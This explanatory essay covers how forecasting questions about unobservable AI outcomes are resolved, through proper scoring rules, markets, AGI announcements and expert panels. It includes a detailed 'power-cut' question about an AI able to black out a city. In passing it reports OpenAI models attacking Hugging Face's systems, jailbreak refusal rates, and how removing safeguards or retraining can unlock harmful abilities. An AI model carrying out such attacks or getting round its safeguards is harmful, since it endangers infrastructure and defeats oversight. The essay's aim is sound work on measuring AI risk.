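# Settling forecasting questions about AI outcomes that cannot be observed: expert panels and their disagreements

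## What it takes to settle a forecast, and which AI outcomes cannot be observed

A forecasting question has a deadline, a set of possible answers, and written rules, called resolution criteria, for deciding which answer is right. Forecasters give a probability for each answer, such as 70% for Yes and 30% for No. After the deadline, someone applies the criteria and declares the answer, which is called the question's resolution. Most questions are easy to resolve because anyone can look up the answer, such as who won an election. Some of the most important questions about artificial intelligence are harder because they concern things nobody can observe, such as whether an AI system could have caused a disaster that it never attempted, or whether a cyberattack would have failed if the attackers had worked without AI. One way to resolve these questions is to appoint a panel of experts, but the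 experts may disagree.

### Platforms, markets and prices

On a forecasting platform, participants state their probabilities. Metaculus, one of the best-known platforms, combines recent forecasts into a median and scores each participant once the question resolves. In a prediction market, people instead trade contracts that usually pay $1 if the answer is Yes and nothing if it is No. A trader who thinks Yes is 40% likely therefore expects to profit by buying at $0.30.

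People usually read a price of $0.30 as a 30% chance. Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2006), in *Interpreting Prediction Market Prices as Probabilities*, worked out when that reading is correct. Suppose a trader has wealth y and credence q (the probability a person gives to a statement), and the price is π. If each doubling of wealth is worth the same to this trader, the best number of contracts to buy is y(q − π) / (π(1 − π)), where a negative number means a sale. Every contract bought is sold by another trader, so these quantities must sum to zero across all traders. When wealth is unrelated to opinion, that happens only if π equals the average credence. When wealthier traders tend to have higher or lower credences than others, the price is the average credence weighted by wealth.

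If traders have other attitudes to risk, the price differs from their average credence. The gap is typically under a percentage point when their credences span ten points, but it grows when credences are more widely spread or the price is close to $0 or $1. The economist Charles Manski described an extreme case in which traders are indifferent to risk and stake everything they own. A price of $0.33 then means only that two-thirds of them think the event is less than 33% likely. A market on an AI catastrophe could easily have both a low price and wide disagreement, which would make its price an especially unreliable measure of traders' average credence.

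Until a question is resolved, a prediction market cannot pay its winners and a forecasting platform cannot tell which of its forecasters are good. Who resolves the question varies. On Metaculus, only administrators may do it. On Kalshi, a US prediction market, a staff member decides whether events met the criteria, according to the *Mantic Monday* column of the blog Astral Codex Ten. Polymarket, a rival market, leaves the decision to holders of a cryptocurrency called UMA, who stake coins on an answer and forfeit them to the other side if they lose the vote.

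Metaculus compares resolution criteria to a legal contract. If two careful readers interpret a question differently, one of them will probably get a bad score through no fault of their own. Metaculus therefore advises against asking "When will the United States collapse?" and suggests forecasting the country's score in a named annual report on political freedom instead.

### How scores reward honesty

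The Brier score, which dates from 1950, measures a forecast's error as (p − y)², where p is the forecast probability of Yes and y is 1 if the answer is Yes and 0 if it is No. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the answer is Yes and 0.64 if it is No.

The logarithmic score is −ln of the probability the forecaster gave to the actual outcome. The same 80% forecast receives a penalty of 0.22 after a Yes and 1.61 after a No. This score penalizes misplaced certainty much more heavily. In an example from Metaculus' *Scores FAQ*, a forecaster who moves from 99% to 99.9% improves their score by 0.009 if right and worsens it by 2.3 if wrong.

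Both are strictly proper scoring rules. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, define these as rules under which a forecaster's expected penalty is lowest only when the forecast matches the forecaster's real belief. Under the Brier score, a person who assigns an event probability q and reports p expects a score of q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which simplifies to (p − q)² + q(1 − q). The second term does not depend on p, and the first is zero only when p = q, so the expected score is lowest when the person reports q.

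Many sensible-looking rules lack this property. Suppose a forecaster's score is the probability they gave to what happened, and the question is whether a fair die will show a six. Metaculus calculates that an honest forecast of 17% earns 0.72 on average, while an exaggerated forecast of 5% earns 0.80.

### What a wrong answer teaches

Under a proper scoring rule, forecasters maximize their expected score by reporting how likely they really think the resolver is to declare each answer. If the resolver may be wrong, this means predicting the resolver's errors too.

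*Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) analyses a simple version of the problem, in which the declared answer is wrong with probability η whether the truth is Yes or No. A statement with true probability p is then declared Yes with probability η + (1 − 2η)p. At an error rate of 10%, somebody who is 95% sure of Yes should report 86%, and somebody who puts Yes at 1% should report almost 11%. The paper also compares two forecasters who both know the true probabilities, which are spread evenly between 0 and 1. One reports them unchanged, and the other never reports a probability below a floor t or above 1 − t. The second forecaster gets the better logarithmic score, and the best floor is 2η/(1 + 2η), or about 9% when one answer in twenty is wrong. The advantage is small (about 0.005 per question at that error rate), but it rewards forecasters for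 reporting less confidence than they have reason to hold.

Errors at this rate are realistic even for ordinary questions. Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, had AI agents write and resolve 1,499 questions on current affairs, then hired an expert forecaster to recheck 100 of the answers. Two were plainly wrong, and in two more cases the agents had answered a question that should have been left without an answer. The researchers estimate that Metaculus has historically annulled about 8% of its questions, which means cancelling them without scoring the forecasts.

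Random errors do less harm than errors that mostly run in one direction, which are likely when an outcome is hard to observe, because people record No if they have seen nothing. Suppose that a true Yes is discovered only one time in ten, and that a true No is always recorded correctly. A forecaster with a credence of 70% then gets the best expected score by reporting 7%. Years of such feedback would lead forecasters to mistake events that are rarely discovered for events that rarely happen. *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh, 2024) describes the same problem in markets on claims without a fixed resolution, where traders often end up predicting whether someone will prove the claim.

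Faulty measurements can also distort the ranking of forecasts. *Forecast evaluation with imperfect observations and imperfect models* (Naveau and Bessac, 2018), which uses examples from weather and climate data, warns that the forecast that looks best against such measurements may not be the best against the real weather. Statisticians can correct for this if they know how often the recorded answer is wrong in each direction. *Surrogate Scoring Rules* (2018) sets out such a correction, and *Replication Markets* (2020) takes it up for forecasts of whether published research is reproducible. It is hard to find a substitute answer with known error rates, and for an outcome that nobody has ever observed, there is no record from which to calculate them.

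### The power-cut question

Consider the following question, the power-cut question for short:

> By 31 December 2028, did an AI system exist that could have cut a large city's electricity for a week without human help, whether or not it tried?

If, before the deadline, an AI system blacks out a large city for a week without human help, the answer is Yes. If no such blackout happens, we learn very little about whether a system could have caused one. Perhaps none had the ability, or perhaps one did but nobody told it to attack a grid, or its developer kept it off the internet. Answering No because no blackout happened would treat a question about ability as a question about whether an attack took place.

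In its guidance, Metaculus warns against questions like this, where one answer has a clear route to resolution and the other has none. Suppose the administrators resolved the question Yes after an attack and annulled it otherwise. Annulled questions aren't scored, so forecasters would be scored only if the question resolved Yes, and their best forecast would be 100% whatever they believed.

### Six ways an answer can be out of reach

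The power-cut question concerns an unused capability, which is something a system has not tried to do but would succeed at, under stated conditions, if it tried. This is one of several obstacles to settling a forecast.

Counterfactual outcomes cannot be observed either. Investigators may establish that the people who broke into a hospital's network had an AI model write their code, but they cannot observe whether the attack would have failed without AI help, because the attackers carried it out only once, with that help. *AI safety forecasting questions*, a list that the funder Open Philanthropy commissioned, includes a question about how many researchers would leave work on AI capabilities by 2034 who would have stayed if an organisation had not spent $5 million a year advising them on other jobs.

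Sometimes an event is public but it is hard to tell how much each cause contributed. Suppose that firms hire fewer junior programmers over three years in which AI coding tools spread, interest rates rise and work moves abroad. Anyone can look up the total fall in hiring, but no published figure gives AI's share of it. In *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023) count causal effects among the outcomes that are hard to verify. They also explain why conditional markets, in which bets stand only if a stated condition comes true, may not help. Such a market might show higher mortality with a health measure than without it, even if the measure works, because governments may adopt it only when many people are already dying. A market on AI accidents with and without a licensing law could mislead in the same way if legislators pass the law only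 after a run of accidents.

Secrecy is a more ordinary obstacle. A developer may not disclose that its unreleased model passed an internal test of dangerous skills. The Open Philanthropy list includes a question on how much the Chinese government will spend on training AI models between 2024 and 2040, with a note that China will probably not disclose the figure.

Other outcomes are hard to settle because the concept is vague. The best-known example is artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually described as an AI that can do roughly any intellectual task a person can. People who have studied the same system closely can still disagree about whether it qualifies. A prediction market can avoid this problem by paying out when a named organization declares that AGI has arrived, but its traders are then betting on the declaration rather than on AGI itself.

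The last kind of outcome is one that nobody would survive to score, such as AI killing everyone. Forecasters are scored only if the answer is No, so they score best by reporting 0%, again whatever they believe. The list also includes a question about how much risk of extinction or permanent AI takeover comes from the first training run of 10 to 100,000 times GPT-4's size. If everyone is still alive when the run ends, that would not show whether the risk had been one in a million or one in three.

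### Hidden answers, missing tests and unsettled words

These seemingly unresolvable questions fall into three quite different situations, and a panel of experts is more useful in some than in others.

The developer's test result and the Chinese budget exist, but they are kept secret from outsiders. A panel can help if its members may inspect the records in confidence, but then their access matters more than their expertise, and an accountant might do as well as a professor. A panel without access can still estimate. The list proposes this for Chinese spending, with a "resolution council" giving its best guess in good faith. An audit or a later resolution date would usually be better.

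Even with every log and email the developer holds, investigators might still be unable to settle the power-cut question, because it concerns what would have happened in an attack that never took place. Only letting the system attack a real city's grid could show the answer directly. The questions about the hospital attack and AI's share of the fall in hiring present the same problem. Testing the first would require the same attackers to repeat the attack without AI, and testing the second would require withholding AI tools from half the firms in the economy.

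A panel is most useful here, because partial evidence exists and somebody has to interpret it. The system may have broken into simulated control networks. Grid engineers know which failures take hours to repair and which take weeks, and earlier attacks show how quickly operators notice. None of this is an observation of the answer, and weighing it takes knowledge of both AI systems and electricity supply. Metaculus already has a mechanism of this kind, the Resolution Council, which consists of one or more people with authority to resolve a question that the site considers potentially among its top 1% for impact.

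The list itself raises a good objection to such panels, which is that a council would not necessarily know more than the forecasters about the risk from a giant training run, and this rather defeats the purpose. Forecasters would be earning points for guessing the opinions of people who know no more than they do. Whether the objection succeeds depends on how much evidence emerges between the forecast and the verdict, which is the single answer that the criteria derive from the panel's individual judgements. A panel that meets in 2029 to settle the power-cut question could have two or three years of test results and incident reports that a forecaster in 2026 lacked, and perhaps confidential material as well. Much less new evidence would have emerged about the extinction risk of one past training run. The case for a panel is therefore fairly strong on the power-cut question and weak on extinction.

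Neither access to the facts nor a test helps when the meaning of a question's words is unsettled. Polymarket traders bet over $100 million on whether Volodymyr Zelensky, the Ukrainian president, would wear a suit. Everyone could see photographs of the jacket he wore, but according to *Mantic Monday*, the voters deciding the question switched sides several times before they settled on No. Metaculus annuls a question when reality is clear but the question is not, and resolves it as Ambiguous when reality itself is unclear.

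A panel can rule on what a word in a question means, but expertise in AI gives its members no special insight into what the question's author meant. A ruling after the deadline also changes the terms for people who have already made forecasts, so the panel should rule before anyone makes one.

The wording of the power-cut question is also somewhat ambiguous. It leaves open how big a city must be to count as large, whether an engineer restarting a crashed server counts as human help, and whether a system that would succeed one time in five "could" have done it. If panellists disagree about whether engineers would restore the supply within three days, their disagreement is about power grids, and further evidence might resolve it. But panellists can also agree on every fact about the system and still disagree about whether succeeding one time in five counts as "could".

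## Choosing between an observable event, a declaration, a survey and a panel

Anyone writing a question about an outcome that nobody can observe has to choose another way to settle it. One option is an observable event or measurement that stands in for the outcome, such as a reported incident or a benchmark score. Other options are a company's declaration, a published survey of experts, one named judge or a panel. If none of these produces an answer, the administrators can annul the question. A panel is usually the slowest and most expensive option, so it makes sense to consider the others first. AGI is a good case for comparing the options because people have tried nearly all of them on it.

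### Stand-ins for AGI

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, it reported a score of 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark that puts an AI system into game-like environments without instructions and tests whether it can work out the rules and the goal. Human testers solve essentially all of these environments. If somebody had asked, as a stand-in for AGI, whether any AI would reach 90% on this benchmark by the end of 2026, the answer would depend on the software around the model. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* reports that Astra scored 99.9% in a setup that let it keep its reasoning from one move to the next. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, also has a standard setup that removes this reasoning after every move, so that it can compare different companies' models fairly. Astra scored 62.7% in that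 setup.

A careful question writer could avoid this problem by specifying the setup, but no wording would make a high score proof of AGI. The foundation warned about this when it launched the benchmark, and its president, Greg Kamradt, repeated the warning after Astra's result. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* quotes him as writing, "We are not claiming that it is AGI." The benchmark's puzzles are closed and deterministic, unlike most work people do.

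A benchmark can also fail as a stand-in if nobody publishes the relevant score. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as a highly autonomous system that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. GDPval, the company's own benchmark of economically valuable tasks, covers 44 occupations. But Tech Trenches' *OpenAI Changed the AGI Deal. Then Declared the Era* points out that OpenAI left GDPval out of both the launch announcement and the safety document for Astra. A question that relied on OpenAI's own GDPval score for Astra would have had no answer at launch.

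Companies can also raise the scores they do publish. Two Stanford doctoral researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, accused OpenAI of "benchmaxxing", which means rerunning a test with slightly different prompts, software or amounts of computing power in search of the highest score. A large prediction market on the result would give a company's employees another reason to do this.

Real interest rates, meaning rates after inflation, would be much harder for one company to manipulate. Roytburg (2026), in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*, reports economists' argument that these rates should reflect any explosive growth AI is about to bring. People who expect to be much richer soon have less reason to save, and firms that expect rapid growth want to borrow more, so both should push rates up. But these rates reflect what investors expect about growth, and an AI could meet the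 charter's definition inside a laboratory without investors knowing. Rates also move for other reasons, such as government borrowing.

### Markets that pay on an announcement

Prediction markets have mostly settled AGI questions on an announcement by OpenAI, which avoids the need to define AGI. *When will OpenAI achieve AGI?*, a page on the crypto app Solflare, shows the rule for the Kalshi market. The market pays "If OpenAI announces that they have attained AGI by Dec 31, 2029", and the rule includes the line "Outcome verified from OpenAI." The prices on the page imply a 15% chance of an announcement before 2027 and a 44% chance before 2030.

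Polymarket's rule is broader. Struct's *openai announces it has achieved agi in 2025* reproduces the 2025 version, which paid out if "OpenAI or an official representative of the company announces that it has created" AGI. The main source was official information, but "a consensus of credible reporting" also counted. Yes shares ended up trading at a tenth of a cent. ClearMarket's *Will OpenAI announce it has achieved AGI before 2027?* listed Polymarket's market on an announcement before 2027 at 12% in early June 2026.

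OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, ended the press briefing for Astra with "Welcome to the AGI era." He had said that he personally believed the company had reached AGI, but he left users to decide whether Astra qualified, according to Fried (2026), in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*. When a reporter asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, Brockman replied that no contract depended on the term any more and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept", as quoted by Siegler (2026) in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*.

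It is unclear whether this was an announcement that OpenAI had achieved AGI. Brockman is the company's president and was speaking at its official briefing, and some journalists took him at his word, as in Constantin (2026), *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived*. But he was giving a personal opinion, and he did not say yes when asked for the company's position. Business Standard notes that the launch materials contained no formal claim. Days earlier, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had reportedly called AGI "an irrelevant marketing term" at best, according to Hindustan Times' *GPT-6 Astra*. OpenAI had once written that its board determines when the company has attained AGI, and the board did not do so at the briefing.

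Kalshi's wording seems to favour No, because OpenAI itself must make the announcement and Kalshi has a record of reading contracts literally. The Paypers' *Kalshi builds internal AI agent for its contracts* describes a market on whether a Netflix executive would say "Warner Bros" on an earnings call, which Kalshi settled as No because the executive said "Warner Brothers".

The case for Yes is stronger on Polymarket, whose 2025 wording would treat Brockman as an official representative and count press reports. But press reports did not agree, and the Swiss newspaper Blick, in *OpenAI spuckt grosse Töne*, reported that he dodged the question of an official declaration. ClearMarket classifies the current contract as having several sources and no tie-break, so holders of the UMA cryptocurrency would have to choose between the sources if traders disputed the result. A rule could have dealt with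 this in advance. *Will OpenAI say GPT-5 is AGI?*, a question on the play-money site Manifold, explicitly counted "statements from key executives", so Brockman's remark would have been much more likely to qualify under that wording.

The Polymarket contract seems to have stayed open after the briefing. Four days later, on 7 September, Benzinga's *Jensen Huang Saya AGI Has Arrived* (2026) still discussed what crypto bettors thought OpenAI would announce before 2027. It is unclear whether either exchange has since ruled on the remark.

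*Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'* (Revell, 2026) reports a much plainer declaration, but neither market counts it because Huang does not speak for OpenAI, which used Nvidia's chips to train Astra. A price of 12% is therefore only the chance that particular people will use particular words by a particular date. OpenAI could build AGI without announcing it, or announce AGI early to attract customers.

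Insiders also have an unusual advantage here. Drew, in *When Will We Reach AGI*, reports that companies are scrambling to stop employees from betting on confidential information. *Mantic Monday* is less concerned, arguing that insider trading hurts other traders but makes prices more accurate. It probably does make prices better at predicting the announcement, but an employee who has seen a draft press release may be no better than anyone else at judging whether the model deserves the name. A senior executive could even place a bet and then word the announcement to win it.

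### The panel in the Microsoft–OpenAI contract

OpenAI and Microsoft once had a plan for checking such a declaration. Their partnership began in 2019, and for years it included a clause under which Microsoft would lose commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI achieved AGI. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) traces how the clause changed.

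The charter's definition of AGI was too vague for a contract worth billions. According to press reports, a 2023 agreement counted AGI as achieved only when OpenAI had systems able to generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. Profit was a strange proxy, since a company could earn that much from software that falls far short of human ability. And because the agreement required only the ability to generate the profits, somebody would still have had to judge what the systems could earn unless the money had already come in.

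In October 2025, OpenAI and Microsoft added a requirement that "an independent expert panel" verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI (OpenAI, 2025). A lot of money depended on the panel's decision, because OpenAI would share revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified AGI. Microsoft would also keep its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until then or through 2030, whichever came first. Its rights to models and products ran through 2032, whether or not the panel had verified AGI.

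On 27 February 2026 the companies said that the contractual definition and the process for applying it were unchanged. On 27 April they announced that OpenAI's revenue-share payments would continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". No verdict from the panel became public, and Willison concludes that the April announcement ended the AGI clause.

According to the October announcement, the panel would be independent and expert, and would act only after OpenAI had declared AGI. The announcement did not name the members, explain who would appoint them or give the standard they would apply. An outsider forecasting the verdict would not have known whether the members would use the charter's definition, the profit test or something else.

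A panel made sense because OpenAI stood to save money by declaring AGI and Microsoft stood to lose by accepting the declaration. But the panel could only stop OpenAI from declaring AGI too early. If OpenAI had built AGI and not declared it, the experts would have had nothing to verify. A panel for a forecasting question should meet on a fixed date, whether or not anyone claims the outcome has occurred.

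When Brockman spoke, 129 days after the April announcement, the revenue-share payments no longer depended on AGI. Under the October terms, lawyers might well have had to decide whether his remark counted as a declaration before any expert could assess whether it was true.

### Surveys, and which survey counts

A published survey seems to avoid these conflicts of interest. The organisation AI Impacts surveys AI researchers about the future of the field, and question writers can use the results for free. Many researchers respond, and traders have no say in who they are.

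Manifold's *The probability of "extremely bad outcomes e.g., human extinction" from AGI* (2024) is a market on whether the median respondent in the "next" survey of AI researchers will give such outcomes more than 5%. The market's creator knew of surveys in 2016 and 2022 and thought the next might come in 2028. But AI Impacts had already surveyed 2,778 researchers in 2023. Their median was exactly 5%, so the answer would be No if that survey counted. AI Impacts also ran a survey in 2024 but had not published the results by March 2026, when the market was about to close.

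With six days left, a trader asked which survey would settle the question. The creator chose the unpublished one, because the market had opened in 2024, and extended the deadline. The same trader had earlier bet on No when Yes was at 80%, partly because the 2023 survey might count, so the disagreement was partly about which survey was the "next" one.

The surveys also contain more than one question about catastrophe. According to the trader, the general question about AI's long-run impact had a median of 5% in 2022 and 2023, while a question about humans losing control of AI had a median of 10%. The market's description quotes the general question, which should settle which one counts, but with a looser description the market could have resolved either way. The 5% threshold is also a problem because people tend to give round numbers. A median of exactly 5% is therefore quite likely, and the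 result can then depend on whether the rule requires "more than" or "at least" 5%.

A question writer can prevent most of this by naming the survey's year, the exact survey question and the statistic, and by stating what happens if the results never appear. A survey still measures opinion, which is fine if the forecasting question is about opinion, as on Manifold. But if the forecasting question is about what a system can do, most respondents will answer from general knowledge, without having studied that system.

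### One judge or several

Manifold's *Will OpenAI hint at [read description] or claim to have AGI* covered the possibility that OpenAI would act as though it had AGI without directly claiming it. Its creator could not define "hint at" exactly, so they promised to judge that part personally and subjectively, and not to trade in the market.

This is a reasonable arrangement for a small question. A single judge can decide in an afternoon, and someone is clearly responsible for cases like Brockman's remark. But forecasters have to predict how one person thinks, and nobody learns whether another judge with the same information would have ruled the other way. The arrangement also fails if the judge loses interest or falls ill.

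A panel costs more and takes longer, and its members may not agree, but their disagreement is informative. If seven experts study the same test results and split four to three, readers know not to put too much weight on the verdict, whereas a single judge would give them only a Yes or a No. A panel can also combine knowledge that one person rarely has, such as experience of both AI systems and electrical grids. Deciding whether Brockman made an announcement doesn't require that range of knowledge, so paying seven specialists to do it would be a waste.

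### What annulment costs

Annulling a question spares forecasters bad scores, but it also takes away good ones, and the questions that administrators annul are probably not typical. If they annul the hard questions and keep the easy ones, a forecaster's record will be weak evidence of how well they handle hard questions.

Annulment can also change what forecasters should report. Suppose a forecaster has credence q in Yes. The chance that the question gets an answer is a if the truth is Yes and b if it is No. Only answered questions are scored, so under a proper scoring rule the best forecast is qa / (qa + (1 − q)b).

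A developer might give a panel its test records when they are reassuring and often withhold them when they are not. If the panel then reaches a correct verdict in 90% of cases where the truth is No but only 45% of cases where it is Yes, and the administrators annul the rest, a forecaster who believes Yes is 30% likely should report about 18%. If the panel were equally likely to reach a correct verdict in both cases, the forecaster should report 30%. Annulment therefore does least damage when its cause is unrelated to the answer, as when a survey organisation closes for lack of money.

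In a market, traders' money may be tied up for years. Traders who are about to lose also have an incentive to argue that a question is too ambiguous to settle. The rules should therefore list the grounds for annulment in advance and state what each contract pays if the question is annulled. If traders are refunded the purchase price, for example, someone who bought at $0.10 and still holds the contract at $0.60 loses the $0.50 gain.

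### The options applied to the power-cut question

The table gives a possible rule of each kind for the power-cut question.

| Option | Possible rule for Yes | What it would actually measure |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | An AI completes a particular simulated attack on a grid's control network | Skill against a simulated network, probably without engineers trying to restore the supply |
| Incident | An AI blacks out a large city for a week | Ability combined with an attempt, and investigators' success in tracing it to an AI |
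| Declaration | A developer announces that its model could do this | What the developer believes and is willing to admit |
| Survey | The median respondent in a particular survey puts the chance above 50% | The opinion of people who mostly have not studied the evidence |
| One judge | A chosen specialist in grid security decides on Yes | One informed person's reading of the evidence |
| Panel | Most members of a chosen panel decide on Yes | Several informed people's reading of the evidence, and how far they differ |
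| Annulment | None, because the question gets no answer | Nothing |

A developer's declaration might look better here than it did for AGI, because developers already test for related abilities. OpenAI has designated Astra as its first model to reach the "critical" cybersecurity threshold in its safety framework. According to Fried, this means the model can potentially find and exploit unknown vulnerabilities in well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. An attack on a grid might require much the same skills. But the designation does not cover how long the electricity would stay off, which also depends on how quickly engineers can isolate damaged equipment and restore the supply by other means. The designation also led OpenAI to slow the model's release and restrict some of its functions, so a less scrupulous developer might avoid declaring that its model had reached such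 a threshold.

Incidents don't reveal capabilities that go unused, and they may also be discovered only after a question's deadline. In July 2026, OpenAI models attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and Blick reports that OpenAI noticed the suspicious activity only days later. If a question's deadline had fallen in between, the attack would have happened in time but been confirmed too late. Polymarket had a dispute of this kind in 2026 over whether a bitcoin sale by the company Strategy only had to happen by the deadline or also had to be confirmed by then.

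The arrival of AGI may also be recognised only after a question's deadline. Brockman suggested that people looking back in a couple of years might date it to about the time of Astra. If they do, settling a market on AGI by the end of 2026 as No at its deadline could be a mistake. The power-cut question should therefore require the system to exist by 31 December 2028 but let the panel consider evidence that appears until, say, the end of June 2029.

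### A procedure for choosing

A stand-in is good enough if learning its result would nearly settle the real question. Suppose a question writer gives the power-cut question a 20% chance of Yes. They expect a capable system to pass a simulated grid attack 90% of the time, and think there is a 30% chance of a pass even if no system could carry out a real attack. By Bayes' rule, a pass raises the probability of Yes to 43% and a failure lowers it to about 3%, so only a failure would nearly settle the question.

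This suggests the following procedure:

1. Decide what the question is really about. If it is about whether OpenAI will announce AGI, use a declaration, and specify who must make it and whether a personal opinion counts. If it is about what researchers believe, use a survey.
2. Otherwise, look for a stand-in, and estimate how often it would happen without the real outcome and how often the real outcome would occur without it. If both are rare, use the stand-in, and name the exact version and source.
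3. If the stand-in is reliable in only one direction, use it only in that direction. A week-long blackout that investigators trace to an AI acting alone can settle the power-cut question as Yes. The absence of a blackout must not settle it as No.
4. Leave the remaining cases to judgement. One judge is enough if the task is mainly to read a statement and apply a rule. Use a panel if the judges must weigh incomplete evidence from several fields, provided that they will know substantially more than the forecasters did.
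5. Reserve annulment for failures that are unrelated to the answer, such as too few panellists being available. If the judges are unlikely to learn anything that forecasters do not already know, don't make forecasters' scores depend on a verdict.

The power-cut question would therefore resolve automatically as Yes after a confirmed blackout, and a panel would decide every other case. A failed simulation could replace the panel only if the question writer had good reason to trust the 3% figure, which would require knowing that the testers had brought out everything the system could do.

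## Wording a question about a capability that was never used

Suppose a panel meeting in 2029 to settle the power-cut question learns that a developer tested an AI system on a replica of a city's grid in November 2028. The system caused a week-long blackout in six of ten attempts. The developer had removed its safeguards and given it a login to the control network, and no engineers tried to restore power. One panellist votes Yes because the system usually succeeded. Another votes No because a real grid has engineers and the released version refuses to attack anything. The words "could have" allow either answer until someone specifies the conditions.

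### What it means to say that a system could do something

The common use of "could" to mean that something has any chance of happening is too loose for AI. Harding and Sharadin (2024) show why in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* with an imaginary program called UNIFORM, which ignores its input and picks every piece of text at random. It has a tiny chance of producing any output, including the exact commands for shutting down a grid, but hardly anyone would say that it has the ability to shut one down.

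According to Harding and Sharadin, most AI researchers use a stricter standard, under which a model can do a task if it does so reliably in at least one set of conditions. This excludes lucky guesses but still counts some coincidental successes. If a user tells a model to answer 57 to everything and then asks for 23 + 34, the answer will be right even though the model hasn't done the addition.

Their own account adds a requirement. A model can do a task if, in some set of conditions, it would reliably succeed when it "tried". They put the word in quotation marks because they don't assume that models have intentions. An output counts as an attempt if the best explanation of it is that it was aimed at the task. Evaluators can check this by varying the input. A model that is really adding should change its answer when 24 replaces 23, but not when "plus" replaces the + sign. Evaluators then discard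 the outputs that weren't attempts and measure how often the rest succeed, although the result means little if few are left.

Harding and Sharadin argue that training a model on human feedback mostly changes how often it attempts harmful tasks and leaves its ability to do them intact. On their account, a model that refuses to attack a grid has not failed at the attack. Similarly, a filter that blocks every harmful output hides an ability the model still has. They admit that their account runs into trouble if training works perfectly. If no prompt could ever get a model to attempt a task, the model seems to have lost the ability, yet it may still be true that it would succeed if it tried. A question writer can avoid this puzzle by stating whether engineers are allowed to undo the training.

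Other researchers focus on how often a system must succeed. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) treats a task as effectively impossible for a model if its success rate is below a bound close to zero, and as reliably solved if the rate is above a second, higher bound. Many of the systems a panel has to judge will probably fall between the two. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) describes a different approach, which looks for capabilities in a model's internal computations. Under this approach, a model can add if it contains a circuit that adds, even if the circuit is never active. This would be hard to use for the power-cut question because nobody knows what a circuit for blacking out a city would look like.

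For a forecasting question, the most practical definition of an unused capability includes a required success rate. A task the system has never tried counts as a capability if P(success | attempt, C) ≥ r, where C is the set of conditions and r is the required rate, both of which the question writer must specify.

### Seven conditions that can change the answer

Each of the following choices could change the panel's answer about the system tested on the replica grid.

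1. Which version of the system counts? Developers save many versions of a model, known as checkpoints, and the strongest may never leave the company. If the replica test used an unreleased checkpoint, a question about released systems gets a No and a question about all systems may get a Yes.

2. Are the safeguards on? In OpenAI's tests with prompts designed to get around its safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden cyber requests, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). A criminal with an ordinary account might therefore fail where the developer's own staff, or a thief with a copy of the model, would succeed.

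3. What tools and budget does the system have? The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, usually limits them to 2.5 million tokens (short chunks of text) per task in its tests of individual cyber skills. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 always solved five of the six longest tasks within this limit. It solved the sixth on every attempt once AISI removed the limit.

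4. How much may people help? Somebody gave the system its login to the control network. If it had to obtain the login itself, it might never have got started. Harding and Sharadin also separate what a model can do from what a person can do with it, and an inexperienced programmer might manage to write malware with a model that couldn't do so alone.

5. How hard do evaluators try to draw the ability out? *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) calls a capability latent if prompting or steering a model is enough to bring it out, and absent if the model needs further training. But the line is blurry. Harding and Sharadin treat a retrained model as a new one, yet they accept that if very little retraining is needed, the original probably had the ability already. With no limit on retraining, engineers could teach the system the whole attack and the answer would nearly always be Yes.

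6. How do the defenders respond? Nobody defended the replica. Engineers at a real electricity company might disconnect the damaged controls and operate equipment by hand, which could turn a week-long blackout into one of two days.

7. How often must the system succeed? Six successes in ten would meet a required rate of 50% but not one of 90%. The number of attempts matters too. A system that succeeds one time in ten has a 65% chance of at least one success in ten independent attempts.

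Even a 10% chance of blacking out a city is alarming, which may be a reason to set a low required success rate for such a harmful act. However, low rates are hard to check. A system with a 10% success rate would fail ten times in a row about 35% of the time, so ten failures could not reliably distinguish it from a system with no ability.

### The power-cut question in full

The following version fixes all seven conditions, along with the meaning of "large city" and "cut".

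> By 31 December 2028, did an AI system exist that would have succeeded in at least half of its attempts to cut off a large city's electricity for a week, if it had tried under these conditions?
>
> 1. The system is any AI model, or group of models working together, that a developer had trained by the deadline, released or not.
> 2. The developer has switched off any filters and monitoring that would block the attack.
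> 3. Five engineers have three months to prepare the system. They may write software for it and train it further, including to stop it from refusing, with at most 1% of the computing power used in its original training. They may not give it a plan of attack or information about a particular grid.
> 4. The system has internet access, ordinary programming tools and $1 million to spend. It starts without access to any electricity company's network and has 90 days to begin the blackout.
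> 5. Once the system has its instructions, nobody who knows its aim helps it. It may hire or deceive people who do not know its aim.
> 6. The grid's operators have the staff, equipment and security they had on 31 December 2028. They receive no special warning and respond as they would to any real attack.
> 7. The system chooses a city with at least one million residents that had no citywide blackout of a day or longer in 2028. An attempt succeeds if at least 80% of the city's homes and businesses have no mains electricity for seven consecutive days.
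> 8. Each attempt starts afresh, so neither the system nor the operators learn from earlier ones.
>
> A confirmed blackout of this kind by the deadline, caused by an AI system without help from anyone who knew its aim, settles the question as Yes. Otherwise, a panel decides using evidence available by 30 June 2029.

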